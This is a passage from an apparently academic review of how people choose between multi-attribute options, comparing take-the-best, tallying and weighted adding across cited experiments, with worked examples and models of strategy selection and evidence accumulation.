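An older method is to watch which facts people look up. Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), in *Empirical Tests of a Fast-and-Frugal Heuristic*, had people buy information about companies before deciding which share was the better investment. A third of the participants fully followed take-the-best, both in the facts they bought and in the shares they chose. This is a strict test, since someone who bought one unnecessary fact would fail it even if their choices matched the rule. The experiment also charged for information, which may encourage people to use less of it.

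### Counts from three studies

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, had 54 people in Paris choose between pairs of job candidates. A table showed each candidate's ratings from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes, such as intelligence and creativity, along with each attribute's weight. With three attributes, the weights were 3, 2 and 1. People had between three and five seconds to choose, and after each choice they learned whether they had picked the candidate with the higher weighted average. They picked that candidate 84 per cent of the time and typically took about a second and a half.

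The researchers classified people by their choices on the pairs where take-the-best and weighted adding disagree. About 69 per cent of people agreed with weighted adding on most of these pairs when there were three or four attributes, and 63 per cent did when there were five. But many were inconsistent, and across all 54 people the average share of these choices that agreed with weighted adding was only 62 per cent with three attributes and 56 per cent with five. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 63 people in another country, only 51 per cent agreed with weighted adding on most of these pairs with three attributes, and 40 per cent did with four. In the two samples combined, the figures are about 59 per cent with three attributes and 53 per cent with four.

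Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices with no right answer. 488 American adults chose between imaginary homes to rent, and 235 chose between real films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer of one film they picked. Each person made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers compared full weighing with five procedures built from three simplifications: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. Full weighing fitted the choices of 40 per cent of people. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. Roughly a fifth of all participants simplified in some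 other way.

Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, asked 1,964 American adults to choose between pairs of immigrants to admit to the country, candidates in a Senate primary, and climate policies. Each person made 30 choices on each topic. The options had six attributes with two possible values each, such as a candidate being in their 50s or in their 70s. The two options differed on every attribute for one group and matched on one to three attributes for the other. Four procedures were compared to see which best fitted each person's choices: take-the-best, tallying, weighted adding and guessing. Take-the-best or tallying fitted best for 68 per cent of people in the first group and 57.9 per cent in the second.

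| Study and choice | People | Procedures compared | Weighing everything | One attribute at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atun and colleagues: job candidates, 3–5 attributes | 54 | Weighted adding, take-the-best | 63–69% | 31–37% |
| Atun and colleagues: repeat, 3–4 attributes | 63 | Weighted adding, take-the-best | 40–51% | 49–60% |
| Morris and colleagues: homes, 9 attributes | 488 | Full weighing, five simpler procedures | 40% for homes and films together | About 50% |
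| Morris and colleagues: films, 9 attributes | 235 | Full weighing, five simpler procedures | 40% for homes and films together | 15% |
| Banavar and Bansak: politics, 6 attributes, no ties | 960 | Weighted adding, take-the-best, tallying, guessing | 29.8% | 53.7% |
| Banavar and Bansak: politics, 6 attributes, ties | 1,004 | Weighted adding, take-the-best, tallying, guessing | 39.9% | 44.6% |

### Why the counts differ

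Atun and colleagues told people how much each attribute counted and corrected them when they chose the wrong candidate. Their result shows that many people can combine attributes in under two seconds when that is the task, but we learn less from it about how often people do so when nobody tells them to.

How much each attribute of a home matters depends on the person choosing it. Someone who cares only about size ignores nothing relevant by looking only at size, so on some definitions they are not using a heuristic. Judging which of two cities is larger is different, because a university is evidence of a city's size whether or not anybody cares about universities. Banavar and Bansak estimate that, for any given attribute, a substantial share of people gave it almost no weight. Some of the people in the table's last column may therefore have ignored only attributes that did not matter to them.

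But people do not always weigh everything when answering factual questions. In a 2007 experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, people learned from feedback which features of an insect made it poisonous. A version of take-the-best that picks features with some randomness fitted their choices and response times better than weighing did. Atun and colleagues point out that take-the-best and weighing gave the same answers throughout the training, so people could come to rely on one feature without finding out that the others could outweigh it.

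The counts also depend on which procedures a study considers. Suppose Carla adds up each job candidate's ratings, giving every attribute the same weight. When take-the-best and weighted adding give different answers for a pair, her choice will usually match weighted adding, because a candidate who loses on the main attribute but has the higher weighted average tends to be well ahead on the others. Atun and colleagues would therefore count her among the people who weigh everything. Banavar and Bansak would classify her as a heuristic user because she tallies, and Morris and colleagues would also say that she simplifies.

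Having more attributes to compare may make people simplify. In the Paris experiment, choices agreed with weighted adding a little less often as the number of attributes rose from three to five. But people were over three times as likely to use a single attribute for homes as for films, even though both had nine attributes. The homes were imaginary and had attributes such as size and nearby traffic, while the films were real and had attributes such as the quality of the plot and the dialogue. More people may have a single overriding concern about where they live than about films, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

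### A one-attribute rule that looks like weighing

People can seem to weigh everything while using only one attribute at a time. Suppose someone compares pairs of job candidates by picking one attribute at random for each pair, with more important attributes picked more often, and choosing the candidate who rates higher on it. If three attributes have weights of 3, 2 and 1, they use the first in half the pairs, the second in a third and the third in a sixth. Over hundreds of choices, each attribute affects their decisions about as much as it would if they weighed all three every time, although they never trade one attribute off against another.

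In simulations by Atun and colleagues, this rule chose the better candidate only 73 per cent of the time with three attributes, which is too low to fit most of their participants. When take-the-best and weighted adding disagreed, it made the same choice as each about equally often. This is expected, because in many of these pairs one candidate leads on the first attribute and the other on the remaining two, so the random rule is equally likely to choose either.

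They then added a threshold. If the candidates differ by less than three points on the attribute a simulated person has picked, that person picks another. This raised accuracy with three attributes to 83 per cent. It also led the classification method to mistakenly put the simulated people in the weighted-adding group in 85 per cent of cases with three attributes, 79 per cent with four and 74 per cent with five. This happens because take-the-best and weighted adding tend to disagree when the lead on the main attribute is small, and a person with a threshold skips small leads.

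Response times can separate this rule from weighing. Take two pairs of candidates with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Gaps between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 8, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 6 | 6, 6, 4 |
| Second pair | 6, 4, 2 | 4, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |

Candidate A's weighted average is a third of a point higher in both pairs, so a person who compares weighted averages should find the two choices equally hard. Someone who looks at one attribute will see a gap of at least four points in the first pair and at most two in the second, and should decide faster in the first. Someone who checks attributes until the gap reaches a threshold should also decide faster in the first pair, because they will have to check more attributes in the second.

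With three attributes, 16 of the 37 people in the weighted-adding group were too accurate for any version of the one-attribute rule. The researchers checked the response times of the other 21. When they simulated the rule without a threshold, the simulated decisions were faster when the candidates' strengths and weaknesses were further apart (a correlation of −.18). The average correlation for the 21 people was .05, and it was also close to zero with four and five attributes. Across all 54 participants, decisions were faster when the two weighted averages were further apart. Most people in the weighted-adding group therefore probably did combine the attributes, but their choices alone could not have shown this.

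### Caring about one thing or looking at only one thing

The opposite mistake is to put people in the take-the-best group when they weigh every attribute but care far more about one than the rest. Suppose Erin gives six attributes of a Senate candidate weights of 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. She makes trade-offs, because the last five attributes add up to 7 and can outweigh the first. But if two candidates differ on every attribute, this happens only when all five favour one candidate and the first favours the other. Because the attributes vary at random, that is true of one pair in 32. In an experiment with 30 choices, Erin will depart from take-the-best about once, which looks like a slip. If she gives the first attribute a weight of 8, she will never depart from it, however many choices she makes.

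Banavar and Bansak confirmed the problem using simulated people. When the simulated people weighed every attribute and one dominated, the model put them in the take-the-best group with high confidence. They also ask how never consulting the minor attributes really differs from consulting them without their ever changing the answer. One difference is that if a new pair of candidates is level on the main attribute, Erin will add up the other five, while someone using take-the-best will go to the next most important one and decide on that alone if the candidates differ on it.

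Ties therefore give a better test. When Banavar and Bansak allowed them, the take-the-best group fell from 53.7 to 44.6 per cent of people, and the weighted-adding group rose from 29.8 to 39.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that ties led some people to consider more information. But the same change could occur if everyone kept the same method and the new pairs revealed more people like Erin.

They use response times to argue that most of the take-the-best group consulted fewer attributes. The weighted-adding group was slowest, followed by the tallying, take-the-best and guessing groups, as we would expect if each considered less information than the one before. They add that if many people in the take-the-best group had weighed everything, the group's response times would form two peaks, one fast and one slow, and they do not. The lack of a second peak is weak evidence, because two equally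 large groups whose times follow bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. People differ a great deal in how fast they read and click, which widens the curves.

The effect of ties on response times is better evidence. Ties slowed the take-the-best group but made no clear difference to the others. Someone who checks one attribute at a time has to check more when the options tie on the first, whereas someone who weighs all the attributes looks at every one anyway. If ties had only moved slow, careful weighers out of the take-the-best group, those who remained would have been faster on average. But people would also slow down if they normally looked only at the attribute that mattered most to them and weighed the others when the options tied on it.

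The response times in Atun and colleagues' study support the opposite conclusion. The people in the take-the-best group were no faster than the people who seemed to weigh everything. They were also slower and less confident when the remaining attributes favoured the other candidate, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the gap on the main attribute, so they had evidently noticed the attributes that take-the-best ignores. The weighted-adding model used the stated weights of 3, 2 and 1, so a person who weighed everything but gave the first attribute a weight of 6 could have ended up in the take-the-best group.

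Finer measurements make it easier to tell people who weigh every attribute from people who use only the most important one. Suppose a tenant gives a home's size a weight of 10 and each of eight other attributes a weight of 1. If we record only which home is better on each attribute, the larger home always wins, because the other attributes add up to at most 8. But suppose we score each attribute from 0 to 1, and home A is larger by 0.2, while home B is better by 0.5 on five other attributes and equal on the rest. A's advantage is worth 2 points and B's are worth 2.5, so a tenant who weighs every attribute should choose B, while one who uses only size will still choose A.

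Morris and colleagues used graded attributes of this kind, and their method identified the right simplifications for at least 80 per cent of simulated people. Their figure of about half for homes is therefore better evidence that people used a single attribute than a similar figure based on yes-or-no attributes. But they only used pairs of homes that differed substantially on every attribute, so they did not test the small differences in size that would best reveal a trade-off.

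The researchers also asked people how they had chosen. People whose choices fitted a particular simplification were about twice as likely to report using it as people whose choices did not. Between 35 and 47 per cent gave a description of their whole procedure that matched the classification, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance. When a person's report and the classification disagree, either may be wrong. People described how they had chosen more accurately than observers who saw the same choices and earned money for working out how they had been made, so people's reports probably contain some information that their choices do not.

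In Banavar and Bansak's political study, the model suggested that many people gave a few attributes a very high weight and the others almost none. The weights people reported when asked directly were not so sharply split. Banavar and Bansak take this as a sign that people have trouble describing their own decisions. But in Morris and colleagues' study of homes, the weights people reported had an average correlation of at least .80 with the weights estimated from their choices, so some of the people in the take-the-best group may have been right that they cared about several things.

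### Do people change procedure between topics?

Most people in the political study had a different best-fitting procedure for at least one of the three topics (66.6 per cent when the options always differed and 76.2 per cent when ties were allowed). Banavar and Bansak conclude that people adapt their strategy to the decision. They also argue that people who rush through surveys do not explain the popularity of take-the-best, because such people would use it for every topic.

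Some of these changes must come from mistakes in the classification. When the researchers simulated people who used take-the-best but chose at random 20 per cent of the time, the model classified 81 per cent of them correctly. At that rate, three classifications would all be right only 53 per cent of the time (.81 × .81 × .81), so nearly half of the people who always used take-the-best would seem to change. The model was less accurate for people who made trade-offs between attributes. When ties were allowed, it classified only 69 per cent of them correctly even if they made no slips, so about two thirds of them would seem to change between topics. These calculations assume that mistakes on different topics are independent, but they show that the true share of people who change could be much smaller than reported.

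People can also seem to change procedure when only their priorities have changed. A voter might weigh everything on all three topics, but care mostly about age when choosing a candidate and about several things when choosing a climate policy. The model would probably put this voter in the take-the-best group for candidates and the weighted-adding group for climate. In the Paris experiment, where the topic and the order of importance stayed the same, people tended to stay in the same group when the number of attributes changed.

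### Weighing two explanations of the evidence

People may also have to decide how to use two competing explanations of the same evidence. Qiao (2026) studied this with 193 students at Purdue University in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*. The students saw two carts, each with an urn labelled X and an urn labelled Y, and knew how many purple and orange balls each urn held. A computer picked one of the carts with equal probability, then picked X or Y with a stated probability. The students saw the colour of one ball from the chosen urn and estimated the probability that the urn was labelled X.

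In one of the nine problems, X and Y were equally likely, and each urn held 20 balls. The numbers of purple balls were:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 14 | 5 |
| Cart B | 7 | 17 |

Suppose the ball is purple. It probably came from urn X if it came from cart A, and from urn Y if it came from cart B. A Bayesian considers both carts. The X urns hold 21 of the 43 purple balls, so the probability that the ball came from urn X is 49 per cent. A simpler method is to assume the ball came from the cart that best explains it and ignore the other. Cart B has more purple balls, 24 against 19, so this "best-fit" answer is 7 out of 24, or 29 per cent. Someone who ignores the ball says 50 per cent.

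Qiao estimated which procedure each student used, allowing for mistakes, from their 27 answers in rounds where they had no financial reason to prefer either urn. The most probable procedure was the Bayesian one for 132 students (68 per cent), best-fit for 33 (17 per cent) and ignoring the ball for 28 (15 per cent).

The first figure does not mean that 132 students calculated the Bayesian answer. Given the composition of the urns, the Bayesian answer in four of the nine problems is exactly the probability the students were given before they saw the ball. In another four, including the example, it is within three percentage points of that probability. In the remaining problem, which accounts for three of the 27 answers, the two carts are identical and the ball is clearly informative. A student who thought the ball was uninformative when the carts pointed in opposite directions, and used it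 only when the carts were the same, would therefore give almost perfectly Bayesian answers. The experiment shows that most students did not rely on a single explanation, but it is much weaker evidence that they averaged the two.

The counts also depend on which procedures the analysis includes and how much error it allows for each. When Qiao removed the procedure of ignoring the ball, the number of participants classified as Bayesians rose to 161. When each type could have its own error rates, the best-fit group grew from 33 to 63, because a looser version of that procedure could account for more of the erratic answers. Qiao also notes that best-fit, which means using one explanation and ignoring the other, was the most common method in a similar 2025 experiment by Aina and Schneider, even though participants were shown the probability that each explanation implied and didn't have to work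 it out.

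## What makes people switch to a simpler rule?

To find out what makes people switch to a simpler rule, researchers change one feature of a task, such as the time allowed, and see whether people's behaviour changes. Comparing studies that count the users of simple rules can't show this, because the studies differ in too many ways.

### Counting the steps

The best-known explanation is that people trade accuracy against effort. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) breaks each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a number or adding two numbers, and measures effort by the total number of steps. *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988) explains how to count the steps.

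Suppose a table shows the weights of four cues and the values of two options on each cue. Someone using weighted adding reads each cue's weight and the first option's value on that cue, multiplies them, and adds up the four products. They repeat this for the second option, reading the weights again, and compare the totals. Someone using take-the-best reads the four weights and finds the largest with three comparisons. They then read the two options' values on that cue, compare them and eliminate the worse option.

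| Step | Weighted adding | Take-the-best, if the first cue decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | 16 | 6 |
| Multiply | 8 | 0 |
| Add | 6 | 0 |
| Compare | 1 | 4 |
| Eliminate an option | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

How many steps take-the-best saves depends on which cue separates the options. If they tie on the first cue, it needs 20 steps, and if only the last cue separates them, it needs about as many as weighted adding. If the first cue separates them, a person who already knows the order of the cues needs only four steps.

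Bettman and colleagues trained seven adults to follow six rules exactly, on a computer that hid each number in a box until they moved the mouse to it. With two job candidates and four attributes, weighted adding took an average of 33 seconds and a version of take-the-best took 18. With six candidates, the times were 155 and 47 seconds. The researchers estimated that multiplying took 2.2 seconds, reading a number 1.2 and adding 0.8.

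To measure how much the extra effort improves choices, Payne and colleagues had a computer apply ten rules to thousands of random problems with two to eight options and two to eight attributes. They scored each rule on a scale where random choice gets 0 and weighted adding without a time limit gets 1. To imitate severe time pressure, they stopped each rule after 50 steps and took the best option so far, or a random one from those not yet eliminated. The table gives the results for four of the rules. Equal weighting adds up an option's values without multiplying them by weights. Elimination by aspects goes through the attributes from most to least important and drops every option that falls below a cutoff on the current attribute.

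| Rule | Average steps | Similar weights | Unequal weights | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .28 | .28 |
| Equal weighting | 85 | .89 | .67 | .72 | .55 |
| Take-the-best | 60 | .69 | .90 | .47 | .59 |
| Elimination by aspects | 88 | .67 | .66 | .49 | .65 |

Under the 50-step limit, weighted adding did worst because it often ran out of steps before it had evaluated every option. Rules that briefly examine all the options did better.

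We can compare the rules overall by subtracting a penalty from each rule's accuracy for every step it takes. With a penalty of .003 points per step and similar weights, equal weighting scores highest, at .89 − (85 × .003) = .64, against .52 for weighted adding and .51 for take-the-best. With unequal weights, take-the-best scores highest, at .72. But for someone whose penalty is a tenth as large, weighted adding scores highest in both cases. Since nobody knows how large the penalty is for a particular person, the theory is compatible with almost any single choice of rule. Its predictions about how people will switch rules when the task changes are easier to test.

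### Time pressure

Payne and colleagues asked 16 students at Duke University to choose one gamble from each of 40 sets of four. Each gamble had four possible payoffs, and the probabilities were the same for all the gambles in a set. The payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes, and for half of the sets the students had only 15 seconds to look. Students in a pilot study had taken about 50 seconds without a time limit.

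With the limit, students opened 17 boxes per problem instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome, 40 per cent instead of 37. These changes show that they hurried and were more selective, but someone can do both without switching to a simpler rule.

The evidence for a change of rule comes from the order in which the students opened the boxes. Weighted adding goes through one gamble at a time, while take-the-best compares all the gambles on one outcome. The researchers' index runs from +1, for someone who only moves within gambles, to −1, for someone who only moves between them. Time pressure shifted the average only slightly, from −.22 to −.28, and the change narrowly missed statistical significance. The students also looked up more than take-the-best requires. With four gambles, the rule requires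 opening eight boxes, and the students opened about twice as many in 15 seconds.

The probabilities had a much larger effect. When one outcome was far more likely than the others, the index fell from −.12 to −.37. This is good evidence for the effort–accuracy account, because unequal probabilities make take-the-best more accurate without changing the number of steps it takes, so the students were not just avoiding work. The four kinds of problem came in random order, so individual students must have changed how they searched from one problem to the next.

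In a second experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds. They worked faster than without a limit but did not change the order in which they opened boxes. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and switch rules only if that is not enough. This sequence is tentative because the comparison is between two small groups.

Time pressure initially made the students much less accurate. On the same scale as the simulated rules, they scored .33 with the time limit and .63 without it in the first half of the session. In the second half, they scored .63 with the limit and .61 without it. They had learned to handle the time limit, even though they saw the outcome of only one gamble, after the session.

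People do not always adapt so well. *When time is money*, a later paper by Payne, Bettman and Mary Frances Luce, studied choices where delay cost money. People generally adjusted, but those told to aim for accuracy had lower expected earnings than those told to save effort.

The step counts are also accurate only if people do arithmetic one operation at a time. Weighing two job candidates on three attributes takes 23 steps by Bettman and colleagues' method, which is about 31 seconds at their estimated speeds, or more than 20 without the time for moving the mouse. Yet people in Atun and colleagues' experiment, who saw all the ratings at once, typically chose in a second and a half. Those who seemed to weigh everything were no slower than the rest. People evidently have a quicker way to combine numbers they can see, so counting steps probably exaggerates how much effort a simple rule saves.

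### A price on information

In the share-picking experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, each fact about the companies cost 1p and a right answer earned 7p. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, points out that anyone who bought all six facts could keep at most 1p, while guessing earned 3.5p on average. By the end, 11 of the 24 participants most likely used take-the-best, nine seemed to weigh more of the evidence, and four chose more or less at random.

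A person who carefully weighed all the costs and benefits in this experiment would also stop at the first cue that differed, so stopping early is not necessarily a sign of a heuristic. The best cue had a validity of .90. Suppose that it favours one share and that the next two cues have validities of .85 and .80. If the cues are independent, the second cue alone can never outweigh the first, so buying it is useful only if the third might agree with it. Using both extra cues would correct a wrong choice in 6.8 per cent of cases (.10 × .85 × .80) and replace a right choice with a wrong one in 2.7 per cent (.90 × .15 × .20). The net gain of 4.1 percentage points is worth about 0.3p, and the information costs more than a penny.

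High prices may also put people off buying information that is worth having. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) describes experiments by Arndt Bröder and colleagues that avoid this problem by keeping the price of information the same and varying the payoffs. Take-the-best earned more in some conditions, and a form of weighted adding earned more in others. Across 11 conditions, the share of people who seemed to use take-the-best rose with its relative payoff (a correlation of .83). Most people used the more profitable rule, but in every condition a sizeable minority did not.

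Bröder and Newell report that people in these tasks tend to start by buying and weighing a lot of information, and only later learn what they can ignore. In another of Newell's experiments, 38 per cent of people kept paying for a useless cue.

### Searching memory

Even when facts are free, recalling them from memory can take effort. In 2003, Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested this with an invented murder case. Participants learned four facts about each of ten suspects, such as what kind of dog they had, until they could recall 90 per cent of the facts. They found out only afterwards how many witnesses had reported each detail at the scene, which told them how important each kind of fact was. This order kept them from forming an opinion about the suspects while they were learning. They then judged which suspect in every possible pair was more likely to be guilty.

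When people saw only the suspects' names and portraits and had to remember the other facts, 44 per cent seemed to use take-the-best, compared with 20 per cent when the facts were on the screen. The experiment had 50 people, so those percentages represent about 11 people and five, but related results point the same way. In a later experiment with 114 people, 47 per cent seemed to use take-the-best if they had learned the facts as words, compared with 26 per cent if they had learned them from pictures. People may recall several facts at once from a picture, which would make it easier to consider them all.

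Response times also suggest that these people stopped searching early. In five experiments of this kind, people whose choices fitted take-the-best took about 1.3 seconds longer for each extra cue they had to recall before finding one that differed between the options. For people whose choices fitted weighted adding, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

A distracting task pushed people towards take-the-best when they relied on memory, as expected if mental effort makes people simplify. In one experiment, 53 per cent of people with a second task seemed to use take-the-best, against 34 per cent without one. But distraction had the opposite effect when the facts were on the screen. Bröder and Schiffer had some participants count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits while they chose shares. Take-the-best paid slightly better in the share task, and 60 per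 cent of the undistracted participants used it, but only 26 per cent of the distracted ones did. Most of the others continued to combine several cues.

Bröder and Newell conclude that combining a few visible facts takes little effort, and that the hard part is figuring out which rule works best. The distracted participants could still weigh the evidence, but had less attention left to notice that they did not need to. This would also explain why, in tasks that favoured take-the-best, the people who used it scored slightly higher on intelligence tests. The conclusion may not extend to harder choices, because these experiments had at most three options and six cues, nearly all of them yes-or-no facts.

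### Learning from rewards

In 2006, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn which rule to use in the same way that they learn which restaurant to go to, by returning to what has paid off. Their theory gives each strategy a score, *q*, and the chance of using a strategy is its share of the total score:

P(strategy *i*) = *q*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (sum of all strategies' scores).

A strategy's starting score is the payoff for a right answer, times a number *w* that is larger for people who learn more slowly, times the person's initial preference for that strategy. After each choice, the strategy the person used gains what it earned, or loses points if it lost money. Nobody can observe which strategy the person used, so the model credits the one that predicted the choice. If several did, they share the credit according to how likely the person was to use each.

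Rieskamp fitted this model to the share-picking experiment. The average value of *w* was 18, so the starting scores add up to 7 × 18 = 126 points. The average initial preference was .59 for weighted adding and .41 for take-the-best, so the two strategies start with 74 and 52 points. Suppose someone with these scores uses take-the-best and gets ten right answers, each time buying one fact and keeping 6p. The score for take-the-best rises to 112, and the chance that they will use it next time rises from 41 to 60 per cent.

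Rieskamp takes the starting preferences as evidence against the idea that people work out costs and benefits in advance, since anyone who did so should have seen from the start that buying a lot of information could not be profitable. But nobody had told the participants which facts were most reliable, and buying several at first is a sensible way to find out. The preferences also varied, with 14 people leaning towards weighted adding and 10 towards take-the-best. The model assigned an average probability of .71 to the options people chose, compared with .50 for a coin toss.

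The theory also predicts that habits will be hard to break. Suppose a person with the same starting scores has used weighted adding 80 times and earned 3p each time. Weighted adding then has 314 points, while take-the-best still has 52. If the payoffs change to favour take-the-best, this person will use it only 14 per cent of the time at first, and take-the-best will need 44 right answers at 6p each to catch up.

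Bröder and Schiffer found this kind of inertia in 2006. They changed the payoffs after 80 choices, and most people kept their old strategy, even after a hint that something had changed. People who weighed the evidence were somewhat more likely to do so than those who used take-the-best. Bröder and Newell explain the inertia differently. They propose that people think about which strategy to use only when a task is new. Response times fell after the first 10 to 20 choices and did not rise when the payoffs changed, which suggests that people did not stop to reconsider. But the learning model also fits these response times, since it does not require deliberation.

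### When recognition is a poor guide

Someone who uses recognition sensibly should rely on it for some questions and not for others. Most earlier evidence for this came from comparing different groups, which cannot show that any one person adjusts. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* (Filevich, Horn and Kühn, 2017) therefore asked 99 Americans which city in each of 70 pairs had more people and, in a separate round with the same pairs, which was closer to Dubai.

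When people recognised only one city in a pair, it was the larger one 77 per cent of the time but the one closer to Dubai only 45 per cent of the time. The researchers used the r-model to estimate that people relied on recognition alone 79 per cent of the time for population and 22 per cent for distance. Of the 99 people, 87 relied on it less for distance. Their other knowledge was about equally accurate for both questions, so they probably relied on recognition less because it was less useful. They were also less confident about choosing the recognised city for distance (44 on a scale from 0 to 100) than for population (53).

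People for whom recognition was a better guide did not rely on it more than others. Filevich and colleagues infer that people have a general sense of which questions recognition can answer, but do not know how well it works for them personally. The first inference is well supported, but the second is less certain because the participants hardly differed in which cities they knew. At least 82 per cent recognised each of eight cities, such as Istanbul and Oslo, and at most 11 per cent recognised each of the other seven. With so little real variation in how well recognition worked for different people, the study could easily have missed a link with how much they relied on it.

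### The strategy selection problem

These experiments show that people often change their behaviour in a sensible direction, but not how they know which direction is sensible. Take-the-best suits a problem in which one cue is much better than the rest, or the cues overlap. To recognise such a problem, a person would need to know how good the cues are and how they are related, and someone who knew that could weigh the cues instead. Comparing the advantages and disadvantages of several rules can also take more work than using any of them. As Rieskamp notes, the person would also need a strategy for making that comparison, then another for choosing that strategy, and so on without end.

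Learning from rewards avoids the regress because a person only has to repeat what worked, not compare the rules. But this kind of learning needs feedback, and people adapt even without it. The students with the gambles saw no results until the end, and the people judging distances from Dubai were paid a flat $3. Both groups must have already known something about when a rule works. A single score for each rule also cannot explain why the students' search changed with how unequal the probabilities were in each gamble problem.

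In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people learn from experience which features of a problem predict how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the best predicted balance of accuracy and speed. In the gamble experiment, for example, a student might have learned that when one outcome is very likely, comparing the payoffs for that outcome is usually enough. The student can recognize such a case by reading four probabilities, which takes far less work than trying out every rule.

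On this account, choosing a strategy takes little effort only if people look at the right features. The relevant feature is easy to see in a table of probabilities, but it is much harder to tell whether a city's football team and its university are separate pieces of evidence. People also have to learn the predictions from past outcomes, and in many areas of life they rarely find out whether they were right. Both theories also assume that people already have a set of strategies, and neither explains where these come from.

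Bröder and Newell raise the possibility that people always collect evidence in the same way and vary only how much they require before deciding. Someone who requires little would stop at the first good cue and seem to use take-the-best, while someone who requires a lot would seem to weigh everything. People would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, but they would not have to choose between separate rules.

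## Are heuristics and full weighing two processes or one?

Researchers who count the people using heuristics assume that using a heuristic and weighing everything are two different activities. Bröder and Newell suggest that people may always collect evidence in the same way and vary only in how much they require. If so, the count is partly arbitrary because it depends on where the researcher draws the line, as a count of tall people would.

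Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, which holds different rules for different kinds of problem. *Adjusting the Spanner* (Newell, Collins and Lee, 2007) instead compares it to a single adjustable spanner, whose jaws open wider when a person wants more evidence. Several theories now take this second view, though they disagree about what people adjust.

### Stopping sooner or later

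Lee and Cummins set out one such theory in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004). A person checks the cues from most to least valid and keeps a running total of the evidence, measured in log odds. Cues that favour one option raise the total and cues that favour the other lower it. The person chooses an option as soon as its lead reaches a set threshold. If the cues run out first, they choose whichever option is ahead.

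The football team, trade fair and university cues from the earlier example have validities of .8, .75 and .7, and therefore weights of 1.39, 1.10 and .85. City A has only the team, and city B has the other two. A leads by 1.39 after the first cue and by .29 after the second, but B leads by .56 after the third. In another pair, city C has all three and city D has none, so C's lead grows from 1.39 to about 2.5 and then 3.3.

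| Threshold | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, after one cue | C, after one cue |
| 2 | B, after three cues | C, after two cues |
| 4 | B, after three cues | C, after three cues |

On these pairs, a person with a threshold of 1 behaves as if using take-the-best, and a person with a threshold of 4 weighs every cue. A person with a threshold of 2 looks past the first cue but stops early when the first two agree, so they follow neither strategy.

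If the cues are independent, a threshold of 2 means stopping at odds of about 7 to 1, or 88 per cent confidence. *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) argues that the confidence a person wants can explain how much information they acquire. We can therefore tell a threshold from take-the-best by when people stop looking. Someone with a threshold of 2 should stop at a cue with a validity of .9, which is worth 2.20, but keep looking after one with a validity of .6, which is worth .41. Someone using take-the-best would stop at either cue if it was the first to differ between the options.

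Lee and Cummins taught people to judge a set of real-world objects, then gave them pairs for which take-the-best and full weighing give different answers. Each person tended to stick to one of the two methods, but people differed widely in which one they used. A model with a threshold matched 84.5 per cent of their choices.

Newell and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 47 students played undercover agents looking for members of a secret society. The clues were the colours of six items of clothing, with validities from .97 down to .55. The students trained on 119 pairs of women for which take-the-best and full weighing give the same answer. They then judged five pairs for which the two rules give different answers, four times from written descriptions and four from pictures. Twelve students made the choice predicted by take-the-best at least 80 per cent of the time in both formats,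 and eight did the same for full weighing. Another nine followed one rule with text and the other with pictures, and 18 were inconsistent.

Take-the-best matched 53 per cent of the choices when applied to every student, and full weighing matched 46 per cent. A model that gave each student a low or high threshold in each format matched 87 per cent, and it still did best after a penalty for being more flexible. But the researchers set each student's threshold in a format according to which rule matched most of the student's choices in that format. The model's predictions are therefore exactly the same as if some students used take-the-best, some weighed everything and some switched between the two. The experiment shows that the students did not all follow the same rule, which is compatible with both the toolbox and the spanner.

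The five test pairs also make it hard to identify people who weigh everything. In four of them, adding up all the log odds gives the better woman no more than about a 53 per cent chance of being the right answer. A student who weighed all six items but slightly overrated the best one would have seemed to be using take-the-best.

Newell and colleagues argue that the toolbox view has trouble explaining differences between people, because on that view the environment determines which rule people use, and all the students had the same environment. The differences are easier to explain if people learn from rewards, as Rieskamp and Otto propose. Both rules were right equally often during training, so students had no reason to switch from the one they started with.

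### A network that settles

In evidence accumulation, people still check one cue at a time. In parallel constraint satisfaction, a network model that Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch applied to these choices in 2008, people consider all the cues at once. This model fitted most of the students Glöckner and Bröder tested.

The network has a node for each cue and each option, and every node has an activation between −1 and 1. A cue has a positive link to an option it favours and a negative link to an option it counts against. Cues that the person trusts more receive more activation, and the two options suppress each other. At each step, every node adds up the activations of its neighbours, multiplied by the strengths of the links. If this input is positive, the node's activation changes as follows:

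new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + input × (1 − old activation)

If an option has an activation of .20, an input of .10 and a decay of .05, its new activation is .20 × .95 + .10 × .80 = .27. Negative input moves the activation towards −1 in the same way. The process repeats until the activations stop changing, and the person chooses the option with the higher activation.

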